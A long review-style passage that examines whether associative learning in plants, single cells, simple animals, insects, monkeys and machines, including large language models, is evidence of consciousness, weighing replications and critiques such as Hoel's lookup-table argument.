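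All 19 undisturbed seedlings grew towards where the light had last been. Of the 26 that got the fan, 17 grew towards where the fan signalled that light would appear. The difference between the groups is large, but it doesn't by itself show learning, because the fan might have disrupted the seedlings' usual growth towards light. If the 26 had grown in random directions, at least 17 would have matched the fan's signal about one time in twelve. A second experiment makes the case for learning a little stronger, because most seedlings trained by day again grew towards the fan.

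Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the main experiment with more plants and a scorer who didn't know how each had been trained. Plants tested with the fan did not differ significantly from those left undisturbed, whether the fan and light had been on the same side during training (61 and 60 plants) or on opposite sides (42 and 40). But the undisturbed plants grew towards the last light only slightly more often than away from it, which made any learning harder to detect.

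In *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020), Gagliano and her colleagues object that light had not reliably attracted Markel's peas, so it could not work as a reward, just as food could not for a dog that did not reliably salivate at it. They suspected that light had leaked between tubes that stood too close together. Markel replies in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'* (2020) that nearly all the light reaching each plant came from its own lamp. Markel argues that the original experiment's result is more surprising, because every undisturbed plant followed a single hour of light after earlier sessions on the other side.

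The failed replication therefore doesn't show that peas can't learn. But the original result needs independent replication, and Markel knew of none. According to a review cited in *Debunking a myth*, a critique of plant consciousness, nobody had replicated any of the positive results from earlier studies, most of which date from the 1960s.

Newer claims rely on different signs of learning. In *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, Vishton and Bartosh (2025) repeatedly gave mimosas two days with light followed by one without. The plants came to move more in the dark hours before a day when light was due. Experience had a lasting effect, but the plants could have adjusted an internal rhythm or counted days rather than linked two stimuli. *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* reports that after tomato plants had received ultrasound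 and drought together, either stimulus alone produced the gene activity associated with the other. Like the pea result, this finding needs independent replication.

### Single cells

The evidence for habituation in single cells is much better. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, explain that critics dismissed Jennings's observations of *Stentor* after a failed replication that used the wrong species. A recent study with the right species confirmed his sequence of avoidance reactions. According to *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists*, *Stentor* can also learn to ignore a harmless mechanical stimulus, and the slime mould *Physarum* can learn to ignore an unpleasant chemical. A slime mould can pass on a learned response by fusing with another cell.

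Whether single cells can associate two stimuli is more controversial. In the 1950s the psychologist Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire into a dish of paramecia, and every third time she coated it with bacteria, which paramecia eat. After this training, more of them clung to the wire even when it was clean. Paramecia that had no training, or had been exposed only to a clean wire, didn't do this. The effect could last for hours, and it lasted longer when the trials were well spaced.

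The main objection is that the baited wire left bacteria in the water, so the paramecia may have gathered where there was food. Gelber replied that she routinely stirred the dish between trials. Katz and Deterline later got the same result, but it disappeared when they stirred the dish vigorously before the test. The psychologist James McConnell remarked that shaking a rat might also stop it from running its maze. Gershman and colleagues suggest that stirring broke the connection between wire and food, just as giving a rat shocks without the warning tone breaks the connection between tone and shock.

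These replies show that the stirring result is ambiguous, but not that Gelber was right. In standard rat experiments, shocks come without the tone many times during training, which is very different from one stir at the end. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium* is more cautious about her work and notes that many studies of learning in these cells lack proper controls. Gershman and colleagues nevertheless find her experiments convincing.

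A 1979 experiment is better evidence because it didn't use food. Paramecia that felt a vibration before each electric shock began to jerk backwards at the vibration alone, while those that received vibrations and shocks at random did not. Other experiments with shock or heat gave inconsistent results, so paramecia can probably learn by association, but this isn't certain.

Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues reported in 2024 that human cells from outside the nervous system share a feature of animal memory. They grew the cells in dishes and gave them pulses of chemicals that imitate the signals a nerve cell receives during learning. Four short pulses with pauses between them kept a memory-related gene control switched on for longer than one continuous pulse did, much as students remember more when they spread out their revision. The cells did not change their behaviour or link two events. The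 result shows that an advantage for spaced practice, which Gelber also found, does not require a mind or a brain.

### Nerves without a brain

Jellyfish and sea anemones have nerves but no central brain, so Mason and Lavery's method doesn't automatically exclude their abilities as evidence of consciousness. In 2023 Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues put fingernail-sized box jellyfish in a round tank with faint grey bars on its wall. These jellyfish live among mangrove roots and judge a root's distance by its contrast with the water, so they took the bars for distant roots and bumped into the wall. Within eight minutes they were keeping further from the wall and turning in time to avoid it more often.

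The researchers then removed one of the jellyfish's four clusters of eyes and nerve cells and showed the cluster moving bars. At first it did not respond to faint bars. After the researchers paired faint bars with weak electric pulses like those a collision produces, it began to send the signals that make a jellyfish swerve. The cluster, which has about a thousand nerve cells, can therefore learn by association when detached from the animal.

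In the same year, Gaelle Botton-Amiot and colleagues conditioned a sea anemone. Animals that had received light and a shock together were more likely to contract at the light alone than animals that had received them at separate times. Yerkes had predicted in 1905 that careful study would probably find such learning. These results show that an animal with a very simple nervous system can learn, but they can't show that learning occurs without consciousness, because whether a sea anemone feels anything is disputed.

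Not every old claim about learning in simple animals has held up. Jaynes relied on flatworms, which have small brains, and Ginsburg and Jablonka included them among associative learners in 2007. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* (2026) recreated a historic experiment in which a light came before a shock. It added a control group that got lights and shocks separately and in random order, because shocks can make an animal more reactive to any stimulus. The historic procedure did not produce a conditioned response.

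### If every living thing is sentient

There are three claims here that can't all be true. Whatever learns is conscious, paramecia learn, and paramecia aren't conscious. Most people give up the first, but the psychologist Arthur Reber and the plant biologist František Baluška give up the last. Arndt, van der Staay and Goerlich (2024), in *Near and Dear?*, quote Reber and colleagues as holding that "All living organisms are sentient", and call the position extreme. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

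1. A cell has to tell food from poison, act on the difference and adjust to what happens to it, or it will die.
2. It can do this only if some things feel good to it and others bad.
3. If early cells felt nothing, it is a mystery how feeling could have appeared later from purely physical parts.
4. So feeling began with the first cells, and all their descendants have it.

The second step is the weakest. Natural selection favours cells that swim away from poison whether or not the poison feels bad to them, and a chemical trace can store the effects of experience. The third step raises a real problem, but putting the origin of feeling earlier doesn't solve it, because the first cells also came from purely physical parts.

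Baluška also argues from plants' sensitivity to anaesthetics. *Plant cognition after Darwin* compares this with the use of such drugs in research on whether fish are sentient. Mason and Lavery mention that the local anaesthetic lidocaine weakens a mimosa's reaction to a lit match. But lidocaine blocks channels that carry electrical signals, and it also suppresses reflexes in a severed spinal cord. It would stop the leaf from moving whether or not the plant felt the match.

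Critics say that plants lack the structures needed for pain. This is a reasonable inference from animals, though Reber could object that it assumes feeling must work as it does in us. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* argues that disputes about plant intelligence are more about interpretation than evidence. That seems fair for the electrical signals that spread through a wounded plant, since nobody denies they exist, but the evidence from the peas is itself disputed.

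Even if Reber and Baluška are right that cells are sentient, this does little to support the learning test, since, as Yerkes saw, nobody would then need it. Their claim is also about individual cells, and a bee made of sentient cells might still have no experience as a whole, just as a crowd of people in pain isn't itself in pain.

### How far this learning goes

None of these systems comes close to showing all five features of unlimited associative learning.

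| Learner | Features shown | Not shown in these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Severed spinal cord | None clearly | Learning about a novel signal or a compound pattern; second-order conditioning |
| Decerebrate mammals | Trace conditioning; learning about a tone; relearning after a swap | Learning about a compound pattern; second-order conditioning |
| Pea | Learning about a novel signal, if the result holds | The other four |
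| Paramecium | Learning about a novel signal, if vibration counts | The other four |
| Box jellyfish and sea anemone | Learning about a simple visual signal, though perhaps not a novel one | The other four |

Birch points out that the spinal rats' signal was a simple shock that already set off a reflex, and that they learned only a first-order association. Relearning in decerebrate cats is closer to the flexible values that Ginsburg and Jablonka require, but slow relearning doesn't show that an animal can change a value quickly.

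If a severed spinal cord feels nothing, its learning refutes the claim that whatever learns is conscious. It also refutes the 2007 version of Ginsburg and Jablonka's theory, which took associative learning in general as the mark of consciousness. If the decerebrate guinea pigs are unconscious, they count against using trace conditioning alone as a marker. Jaynes's claim that learning and consciousness have separate origins doesn't follow, because more demanding learning might still occur only in conscious animals.

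Mason and Lavery propose an experiment that would test part of the newer theory. Experimenters would repeatedly pair a neutral touch with a shock in an animal with a severed spinal cord, then test whether the cord could learn a response that avoids the touch alone. If it could, the cord would have learned something new from a signal whose value was itself learned, and second-order conditioning would be another form of learning that needs no brain.

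## Which animals pass the demanding tests

Rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish are all capable of second-order conditioning. According to Birch and colleagues, experimenters found some time ago that all four can also learn across a gap in time and tell apart new stimuli that combine several properties. Each of them therefore has four of the five features of unlimited associative learning (UAL). The evidence for insects, octopuses and snails is less complete. Mason and Lavery would like to know whether a severed spinal cord is also capable of second-order conditioning.

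### One feature at a time

Honeybees and fruit flies can learn about compound patterns that are new to them. For honeybees, Birch cites 2002 work by Schubert and colleagues on "nonelemental" visual learning. Learning is nonelemental if the animal can't do it just by adding up what it knows about the parts, as in the strict test with a light and a tone.

Experimenters have mostly used smells to test insects for second-order conditioning. For example, a bee that already associates one odour with sugar might learn to respond to a new odour that comes before the first. Hussaini and colleagues reported second-order conditioning in honeybees in 2007, and others have found it in fruit flies.

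Smell is a poor choice for testing trace conditioning, because an odour may linger around the antennae until the sugar arrives. Birch and colleagues say that bees and flies show a simple form of trace conditioning, but that it is hard to be sure the odour has gone. If it hasn't, the insect has shown only delay conditioning, which people can probably learn without noticing the relation between the stimuli.

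The devaluation experiments with rats are the clearest evidence for the fifth feature, quick changes of value. Another common test is reversal learning, in which the rewarded and unrewarded options swap. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (Veit, Browning and colleagues, 2025) reports that crows, pinyon jays, Clark's nutcrackers and two species of scrub jay have passed it, in some cases with several swaps in a row. These corvids, which are famous for their intelligence, may not be unusually good at this test. In some studies, chickens and woodpecker finches did as well as crows, while in others corvids beat chickens, quails and a species of parrot.

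The table gives the results. A dash means that Birch and colleagues' survey lists no result for that feature, not that the animal failed.

| Animal | New compound stimuli | Second-order conditioning | Trace conditioning | Quick change of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, when food is devalued |
| Rabbit, pigeon, goldfish | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Honeybee, fruit fly | Yes, by sight | Yes, by smell | Perhaps, by smell | – |
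| Crows and jays | – | – | – | Yes, in reversal learning |
| Octopus | Disputed | – | – | – |
| Pond snail | – | Yes, with simple tastes | – | – |

Ginsburg and Jablonka conjecture that snails and sea slugs lack UAL, but the pond snail *Lymnaea stagnalis* has shown second-order conditioning, one of UAL's more demanding features. In 2020 they and Birch knew of no experiment that had tested such animals on compound stimuli, and they called the claim that snails lack UAL very tentative. Snails may be capable of more than anyone has tested. Or second-order conditioning may be less demanding than it sounds, since some second-order responses may not involve any representation of the final reward. In that case, Birch's suggestion that it might be a marker of consciousness by itself looks less promising.

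### The missing experiment

The entries that make the honeybee row look nearly complete come from different experiments. Bees learned about compound stimuli by sight and did second-order conditioning by smell. Birch pointed out in 2019 that no one had tested whether bees can do second-order conditioning with new compound stimuli, which UAL requires. A year later he, Ginsburg and Jablonka agreed that the same was true even of rats and pigeons. As far as they knew, experimenters had always studied the features separately.

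Birch thinks only the full set of learning abilities together counts as evidence of consciousness, because people may be able to learn about some new and compound stimuli without consciously perceiving them. Birch and colleagues also accept that the visual and olfactory abilities of insects might rely on separate mechanisms, neither of which amounts to unlimited associative learning (UAL). A bee would then have two sophisticated but limited systems, and no place where information from both comes together.

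In a direct test, a bee might first learn that a certain pattern with a certain smell brings sugar, though neither does alone. A new pattern then appears and vanishes, and the first pattern follows a second or two later. If the bee starts to approach the new pattern, the experimenter makes the sugar unattractive and checks whether the bee immediately loses interest in that pattern.

The last step may be too demanding. Holland and Rescorla found that devaluing food didn't reduce rats' second-order responses, so a rat might fail this test even if it had shown every feature separately. The definition of UAL doesn't specify whether an animal must combine all five features in one task or only be capable of each. Researchers would need to decide that before the experiment, or they could explain away either result.

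### The octopus and the red ball

Ginsburg and Jablonka also attribute UAL to octopuses. Their 2016 paper with Bronfman draws on an experiment in which octopuses got an electric shock for attacking a red ball. The octopuses stopped attacking it but still approached white balls of the same shape. Bronfman and colleagues took this as evidence that the octopuses had learned about a combination of brightness and shape, and so as evidence of sentience.

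Key and Brown reply that nobody has shown that this learning requires sentience. They cite the conclusion, from a later analysis of the circuits involved, that the results fit "a simple feed-forward model". In a feed-forward circuit, signals travel from the senses towards the muscles without looping back. If its connections changed with experience, such a circuit could stop an attack on a red ball even if the octopus did not feel the shock as painful.

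That model weakens this use of the experiment. Global accessibility, one of the eight hallmarks, requires information to come together and then go back out to the systems it came from. If a circuit without loops can learn to avoid the red ball, learning to avoid it doesn't show that an octopus has this hallmark. The octopus may still feel something, because researchers can describe the mechanism of any learning without mentioning feeling, and the fit of a simple model doesn't rule out other loops in the brain that matter for experience.

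The experiment is also weak evidence of compound learning. An octopus that had learned only to avoid things as dark as the red ball, whatever their shape, would still have approached the white balls. To show that it had learned the combination of brightness and shape, the experimenters would also have needed to offer it an equally dark object of a different shape. Ginsburg and Jablonka could therefore accept the feed-forward model and say that this learning was not UAL. That would protect their theory but leave less evidence that octopuses are conscious.

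Key and Brown go further and argue that subliminal learning in people shows that even UAL doesn't require sentience. They rely on two experiments, but neither shows unconscious UAL. Later researchers failed to repeat Pessiglione's experiment with hidden symbols, and Scott's experiment with hidden names and professions showed at most two of the five features.

### Cues too brief to see

Success at a learning task, however hard, doesn't show that the animal felt anything. A stronger design compares how the same animal responds to a cue that people would consciously see and to the same cue shown too briefly for people to notice. If the brief cue is merely weaker, the animal should behave in the same way but less reliably. If its behaviour instead changes in kind, and people's behaviour changes in the same way when they stop seeing the cue, the result is better evidence of consciousness.

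The eye-movement experiment that Gutfreund criticised had this design. *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals* (Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues, 2021) describes another version, in which 36 people guessed which of two treasure chests on a screen held a reward. A star first appeared at one of the chests, and the reward was always in the other. People who could see the star soon learned to choose the opposite chest. When a mask hid the star after 17 or 33 milliseconds, people said they hadn't seen it, and they chose the correct chest less than half the time.

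Rhesus monkeys did the same. They learned the rule with a visible star, but with the brief one they chose correctly only 43.5% of the time and didn't improve over hundreds of trials. As a rough illustration, they would get this score if the star drew them to the wrong chest on 13% of trials and they guessed on the rest. The effect is small, but the researchers calculate that chance would produce a score this low less than once in 5,000 times.

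Scoring below chance is much more useful than scoring at chance. In the experiments where people failed to learn about hidden symbols, perhaps too little information got past the mask to affect them at all. Here the star's position clearly affected the monkeys, because otherwise they would have been right half the time, but they still couldn't learn what it meant.

But a difference in strength can explain a reversal if two processes are involved. A sudden flash might automatically attract attention even when faint, and overriding this attraction might take a stronger signal. If so, as the flash gets longer, the animal will switch from choosing the wrong side to choosing the right one, whether or not it experiences anything. Gutfreund explains the results in much the same way.

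Robert Hampton, a psychologist at Emory University, raises several other objections in *Animal consciousness: Should a new behavioral correlate in monkeys persuade agnostics?* One technical objection is that Ben-Haim and colleagues wrongly call their finding a double dissociation, the standard evidence for two separate mental systems. Hampton says that a double dissociation requires two manipulations with complementary effects on two kinds of behaviour, whereas they varied only the length of the cue and measured performance on one task. (Hampton gives the long cue in the eye-movement task as 250 milliseconds and Gutfreund as 400, but people can see either easily.) His correction is fair, and it leaves open the explanation in terms of strength.

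Hampton's main objection is that the experiment lacks a theory of what consciousness does. People can learn the rules of an artificial grammar without being able to state them, and can learn complex motor skills unconsciously, so he asks why they should need consciousness "simply to look away from a star".

This comparison confuses contingency awareness with stimulus awareness. People who learn an artificial grammar see the strings of letters but don't know the rule, whereas people in the star experiment didn't see the cue. We might be able to learn rules without knowing them, yet be unable to learn what a cue means without seeing it. Hampton is right that no one has explained why looking away from a star should require experience, but an unexplained regularity can still be evidence. His objection does limit how far we can extend the regularity to other animals, because without an explanation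 we can't tell which differences between people and monkeys, or monkeys and bees, would make the task possible without experience.

### Extending the design to other species

Monkeys are among the animals for which this test is least needed, since Veit and colleagues say that researchers are approaching a consensus that all mammals and birds are conscious. Crump and Birch, in *Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals*, think the method would be more valuable for animals whose consciousness is in doubt, if experimenters use a range of tasks. The Yale team had also begun testing dogs. The monkeys' results came out first because monkeys learned the task quickly, according to the Yale Daily News article *Yale study explores visual consciousness in rhesus monkeys*.

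Hampton points to older experiments with a similar aim. Monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex can report where a stimulus appeared in the affected part of their visual field, yet fail to report that there was a stimulus. People with blindsight do much the same. Suitable displays can produce a similar difference between detecting and locating a stimulus in monkeys and people without brain damage.

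*Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys* adds an observation that didn't depend on training the monkeys to report anything. The monkeys searched with their eyes for a particular location, and when they found it, a visual signal indicated that a reward was coming. They stopped searching and looked away if the signal appeared in the intact part of their visual field, but kept looking around the same place if it appeared in the affected part. The researchers infer that the monkeys were aware of the signal in the intact part and confident about what it meant. This result has the same weakness as the star experiment, because a weaker signal might also leave an animal less sure without making it unaware, but the monkeys had no reason to imitate a person who hasn't seen something.

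Using this design beyond primates raises a timing problem. A flash of 17 milliseconds is too short for people partly because human vision is slow. Veit and colleagues report that people see a flickering light as steady at about 60 flashes a second, while three species of small songbird still see the flicker at around 130. A flycatcher might therefore easily see a star that was flashed too briefly for a person to notice. Experimenters would have to vary the length of the cue for each species and look for a point at which behaviour reverses, instead of using the human threshold.

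The most informative version for a bee would combine this comparison with the features of UAL. If she could still learn about a simple brief cue but not about a new compound one, that would match Birch and colleagues' prediction. If she failed with all brief cues, the result wouldn't help, because any learner fails when the signal is weak enough.

### Weighing pain against reward

Besides learning, another kind of evidence about animal experience comes from motivational trade-offs, in which an animal tolerates something unpleasant for a good enough reward. Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni (2025), in *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, mention bees that tolerate aversive conditions to get a better reward. Veit and colleagues consider trade-offs perhaps the strongest evidence about how rich an animal's positive and negative feelings are. But they assume that corvids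 are conscious, so they don't offer trade-offs as proof that an animal has feelings at all.

A trade-off shows that information about harm and reward comes together and affects the same choice, which is more than a simple withdrawal reflex can do. But two opposing inherited reflexes could produce the same result if the stronger overrode the weaker. Learning helps rule this out. If an animal chooses in advance, guided by signs whose meanings it has learned, it must be weighing stored values. If it then adjusts its choice as soon as one of those values changes, fixed reflexes are even less likely to explain its behavior.

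The two kinds of evidence overlap, though. Quick changes of value are one of the five features of UAL, and Birch and colleagues predict that animals with UAL will make trade-offs. An animal might use the same mechanism for comparing values to pass both tests, in which case passing the second adds less evidence than it seems to.

Droege and colleagues propose a broader test that covers both. They look for flexible behaviour, in which an animal adapts its goals as well as its actions to the situation. Key and Brown are sceptical of flexibility too, because circuits in the spinal cord can switch an animal's limbs between swimming in water and stepping on land. This example shows only that actions can be flexible without a brain. The cord doesn't choose whether to go into the water, so Droege and colleagues can keep their test if they insist that goals must be flexible too.

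### Tasks that don't suit the animal

Cabral-Calderin and colleagues object to relying on laboratory tasks at all. Many standard tests of memory and attention require long training and have little to do with how the animal lives. Mammals and birds do well on them, while reptiles, amphibians, fish and insects have had mixed or limited success. A fish that fails may be stressed, or may have no use for the behaviour the task requires. The researchers would rather study behaviour such as play, social interaction, responses to injury and trade-offs, and ask what consciousness does for each species.

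An animal can fail a test because it is stressed or bored, so failure shouldn't be treated as evidence that it feels nothing. This is less of a problem for UAL, because having UAL counts as evidence of consciousness but lacking it doesn't count as evidence against. It does affect claims about which animals lack UAL. It also matters less for the comparison between long and brief cues, because stress or boredom should affect both kinds of trial and so can't easily explain why a monkey succeeds with one and goes wrong with the other.

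Natural behaviour can also mislead by suggesting consciousness where there may be none. Key and Brown note that a male fruit fly can perform its elaborate courtship without a head. They also describe injured octopuses that groomed a wound and shielded it with their other arms even after losing most of the upper part of the brain. But Cabral-Calderin and colleagues cite evidence that octopuses process injury signals centrally, in a way consistent with pain. Both could be true, since a brain can receive information about a wound that simpler circuits are already dealing with.

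Observations in the wild are also often hard to interpret. Veit and colleagues describe a study of ravens, hooded crows and magpies near carcasses, in which members of the less dominant species were more likely to leave cover and feed. These birds may have been more willing to risk meeting a predator because they were hungrier. But no one controlled the birds' hunger or the danger at the site, and Veit and colleagues call this weak evidence of a trade-off at best.

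Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by basing a demanding test on something the animal already does. The honeybees that learned to tell two shades of yellow apart were flying freely and collecting sugar much as they would from flowers. A test with compound patterns, or with one pattern that predicts another, could work the same way.

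## Learning in artificial systems

Rats, honeybees and pond snails can do second-order conditioning, and so can a computer program a few lines long. The program can use the temporal-difference rule, which engineers use in machines that learn from reward:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + value of the next event − old value)

The value of an event is the program's estimate of how much reward will follow it. The full rule also discounts distant rewards, but this example leaves that out. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5. A light has come before a reward of 1 so often that its value is 1, while a tone has a value of 0. The program now gets the tone, then the light, and no reward. No reward comes between the tone and the light, but the light has a value of 1, so the tone gains 0.5 × (0 + 1 − 0) = 0.5. The tone now has value although it has never come with a reward.

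Rescorla and Wagner's rule can't produce this result, because it looks only at the reward that arrives, and here none does. The light loses value on the same trial because nothing follows it. If the reward never returns, the tone eventually loses its value too:

| Trials with tone, then light, and no reward | Value of the tone | Value of the light |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
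| 3 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

Nobody infers from this that the program feels anything. It stores two numbers and changes them. It is also a clearer example than a severed spinal cord, because we know everything that happens inside the program.

A programmer could add other features of unlimited associative learning (UAL) one at a time. Storing a separate value for the light and tone together would let the program learn about a compound, and keeping a short record of recent events would let it learn across a gap in time. The program currently fails the devaluation test because, when the reward becomes worthless, the tone keeps its value until further trials reduce it. To pass, the program would also have to store which event leads to which and recalculate the tone's value. These additions are easy to make for a handful of events. The program's learning would still not be unlimited, but the additions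 show that no single feature requires feeling in a machine.

### Original and derived learning

Birch and colleagues anticipate a stronger version of this objection. They accept that people might build a machine capable of UAL that has no body and few, if any, of the eight hallmarks of consciousness. In reply, they distinguish original from derived ways of having a trait. A computer virus, for example, has unlimited heredity without being alive, but living people had to write the first one. Learning machines similarly depend on evolved learners to build them. The marker implies only that UAL could not have first appeared in a world without conscious beings, so no machine built by people can be a counterexample.

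This is a good reply if the aim is to date the origin of consciousness, but it means we can learn very little about machines from the marker. If a machine has UAL, we can infer that conscious beings existed somewhere in its history, but we already knew that because engineers made it. Looking inside the machine wouldn't settle the matter either. Birch and colleagues claim that the hallmarks are enough for consciousness only in living organisms, so even if a machine had all eight, we couldn't use the framework to tell whether it felt anything.

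The distinction allows for artificial systems to be conscious. If someone assembled an exact copy of a bee, its ability to learn would be derived, but the copy would presumably feel whatever a bee feels. A system's origin affects what we can infer from its learning, because engineers may solve a problem differently from evolution.

A machine could still weaken the framework indirectly. One step of the argument says that evolved UAL requires all eight hallmarks, mainly because the learning seems impossible without them. A machine that had UAL but lacked the hallmarks would show otherwise. Birch and colleagues would then have to argue that the engineers' solution couldn't have evolved. They might be right, just as we can expect a fast land animal to have legs even though engineers put wheels on cars. But they would need evidence about what nervous systems can and can't evolve to do.

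In *When Will Robots Be Sentient?*, Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) are more willing to discuss machines, and argue that a machine could learn about any kind of thing only if it worked in much the same way as an animal with UAL. It would have to be highly sensitive to its surroundings and have an ultimate value, such as its own persistence, that gave a shared context to everything it did and learned. It might also need soft materials that respond to many conditions, and a body that developed in stages along with its behaviour.

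One requirement is an ultimate value, which for an animal is staying alive. Water, shade and a hiding place matter to it because they help it survive. In the temporal-difference program, the reward of 1 is just a number the programmer chose. A programmer could instead make "stay switched on" the goal and score everything else by it, but this alone would hardly make feeling more likely. Bronfman and colleagues claim only that meeting all the requirements would bring us closer to a sentient machine.

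Their view is hard to reconcile with the reply about derived learning, although Ginsburg and Jablonka co-wrote both papers. Finding UAL in a machine is evidence that it has an animal-like architecture if a machine needs one for general learning, but not if engineers can achieve UAL without the hallmarks.

*Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures* (Aksyuk, 2023) proposes a theory that applies to both brains and machines. Suppose a system unexpectedly detects redness, loudness, the shape of a car and a position on the left together. It immediately forms a representation of that particular car. The representation predicts all four features, and fades unless the same combination recurs. Aksyuk identifies the contents of consciousness with the combinations that a system is binding together in this way. On this theory, a machine that learned like this would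 be conscious. The theory connects learning to feeling by treating experience as the way such a system represents its own workings. Anyone who doubts that the eight hallmarks are enough for feeling can doubt this step too.

### How language models learn

Large language models, which produce the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, can learn in more than one sense. A model is a network with billions of connection strengths, called weights. During training, its developers repeatedly adjust the weights to make the model better at predicting text and giving useful answers.

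A trained model can also learn from a prompt, the text it receives as input. If a user explains an invented word and gives two examples, the model can usually use the word correctly in its next answer. Engineers call this in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. In continual learning, the weights would keep changing as people used the model.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that carry out tasks, describes language models as having no memory between calls. Chatbots get round this by feeding the earlier conversation back into the prompt. Developers are also building systems that store notes outside the model and retrieve them later. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel describes deployed models as static, though he notes attempts to add continual learning. So a deployed model has learned in training and can learn within a prompt, but using it doesn't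 usually change its weights.

Behaviour doesn't always reveal which kind of learning is going on. *Differentiable plasticity* (2018) compares networks on a task of remembering patterns they have just received. A network whose connections changed during the task learned to do this with five patterns of 1,000 bits each. A network with fixed connections could in principle do the same by storing the patterns in the activity of extra neurons, but the researchers got one to work only with two patterns of 50 bits each. On that smaller task, the network with changing connections learned 250 times faster.

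### Replacing a model with a table

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, posted in December 2025, Hoel (2026) argues that language models aren't conscious because they don't learn continually. This reverses the learning test by treating learning as something consciousness may require. If he is right, a failure to learn could rule out consciousness in a machine, but learning could not establish it.

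Scientists test a theory of consciousness by using it to predict what a system is experiencing from what goes on inside it, such as brain activity seen in a scan. They compare this prediction with what they infer from the system's behaviour, such as a person's report of seeing red. Hoel starts from this method and asks what happens if we replace the system with one that works differently but gives the same output for every input.

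julianrdcosta, in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, illustrates this with two chips that multiply single digits. One chip works out 7 × 8 in steps by shifting and adding. The other stores all 100 answers and looks up 56. A theory that bases consciousness on the steps must treat the two chips differently, although their behaviour gives us the same reason to credit either with consciousness. A theory that looks only at the answers treats them alike, but then it merely restates the behaviour and no experiment could refute it.

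Hoel applies this to language models as follows:

1. Some lookup table would give the same output as a given language model for every possible prompt.
2. A theory that calls the model conscious but not the table makes different predictions about two systems with identical behaviour. At least one prediction must conflict with what we infer from behaviour, so the theory is false.
3. A theory that calls both conscious can rely only on their outputs, so it is trivial.
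4. So no theory that is both testable and informative can say that the model is conscious.
5. A testable and informative theory of consciousness exists, so the model isn't conscious.

A network with a single, extremely wide layer could also replace the model, and Hoel uses it as a link between the model and the table. He argues that the model is so similar to these replacements that it offers little basis for a theory of consciousness.

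According to Hoel, learning protects people from the same argument. A learner may respond differently when it gets the same input again, which an ordinary lookup table can't do. To imitate a learner, the table would need the learner's whole history as part of each input, and Hoel says that this is no longer the same input. He describes in-context learning as including the history in the input in this way, since a model's prompt contains the whole conversation so far. A theory based on learning isn't trivial either, because an animal can learn something that doesn't yet show in its behaviour.

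Hoel adds that the learning must never stop while the system is conscious, because a static system could replace it during any gap. This is a much stronger requirement than the capacity to learn. Someone watching a sunset would have to be learning at every moment. Hoel accepts that learning may not be enough for consciousness, and that attaching a small learning module to a model might not make the model conscious of its conversations. His argument also leaves open whether a model could be conscious during training.

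### Does learning escape the argument?

Pythia 12b, a small language model, takes up about 40 gigabytes, but a table of its outputs for every possible input would take up about 10^9641 bytes. No one could ever build such a table or observe its behaviour, so julianrdcosta argues that there is nothing to compare a theory's predictions with. Hoel replied under the post that the table doesn't have to be buildable. He wrote that if we could define a machine that would refute general relativity, we wouldn't ignore the problem just because the machine was too big.

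That reply is reasonable, but it makes it harder to treat people differently from language models. Hoel treats them differently partly because we know, at least in principle, how to construct replacements for language models, and may not be able to construct them for people. But if size doesn't matter, we can also imagine replacing a person with a table of everything they might do in response to everything they might perceive in a lifetime.

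Hoel would say that such a table needs the person's history as an extra input. But the table could record each input inside itself and use the whole record to look up its next response. It would then take in exactly what the person takes in, and its responses would change with experience in the same way. It wouldn't be static by Hoel's definition, even though it would still only look up answers. A theory that calls the person conscious and this table unconscious would face the same conflict that was supposed to refute theories about language models.

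Hoel concedes that he has ruled out only static replacements for learners. He suggests that real learning may be impossible to separate into a stored record and something that reads it, which would also rule out the table with a record. This is speculative, and until someone shows that people learn in this way, learning doesn't rule out enough replacements to support his conclusion.

In *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails*, jackmastermind objects to the last step of Hoel's argument, pointing out that we also lack a testable and informative theory of which things compute, but we don't conclude that nothing computes. The lack of such a theory for language models might reflect the limits of science. Hoel partly allows for this, saying that anyone who rejects his assumption can read "non-conscious" as meaning that no informative theory is available, which is a much weaker result than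 a proof that a model feels nothing.

In an earlier post, *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, jacktlab objects that Hoel assumes illusionism is false. Illusionists think that private, indescribable feelings seem to exist but are a kind of illusion. For them, a theory of consciousness may mostly have to explain why a system claims to have such feelings, but Hoel says theories of that sort risk being trivial.

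### People who cannot form new memories

People with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus are conscious, but they can still learn new actions and briefly remember a telephone number, so their cases don't refute Hoel. When a reader of his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, raised Alzheimer's disease, Hoel answered that someone who had completely stopped learning would experience each moment without context and might not survive. He thinks all memory consists of changes in the brain, some of which last longer than others.

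This saves his claim by widening what counts as learning. If holding a telephone number in mind for a few seconds counts, Hoel has to explain why nothing similar happens in a language model. The computer running a model often keeps the results of processing earlier text to avoid repeating the work for each new word. Hoel could say that only lasting changes to connections count, and his remark that in-context learning leaves the weights unchanged suggests this view. But then he needs evidence that such changes accompany every moment of experience in a person with amnesia, and so far he has only suggested that they might.

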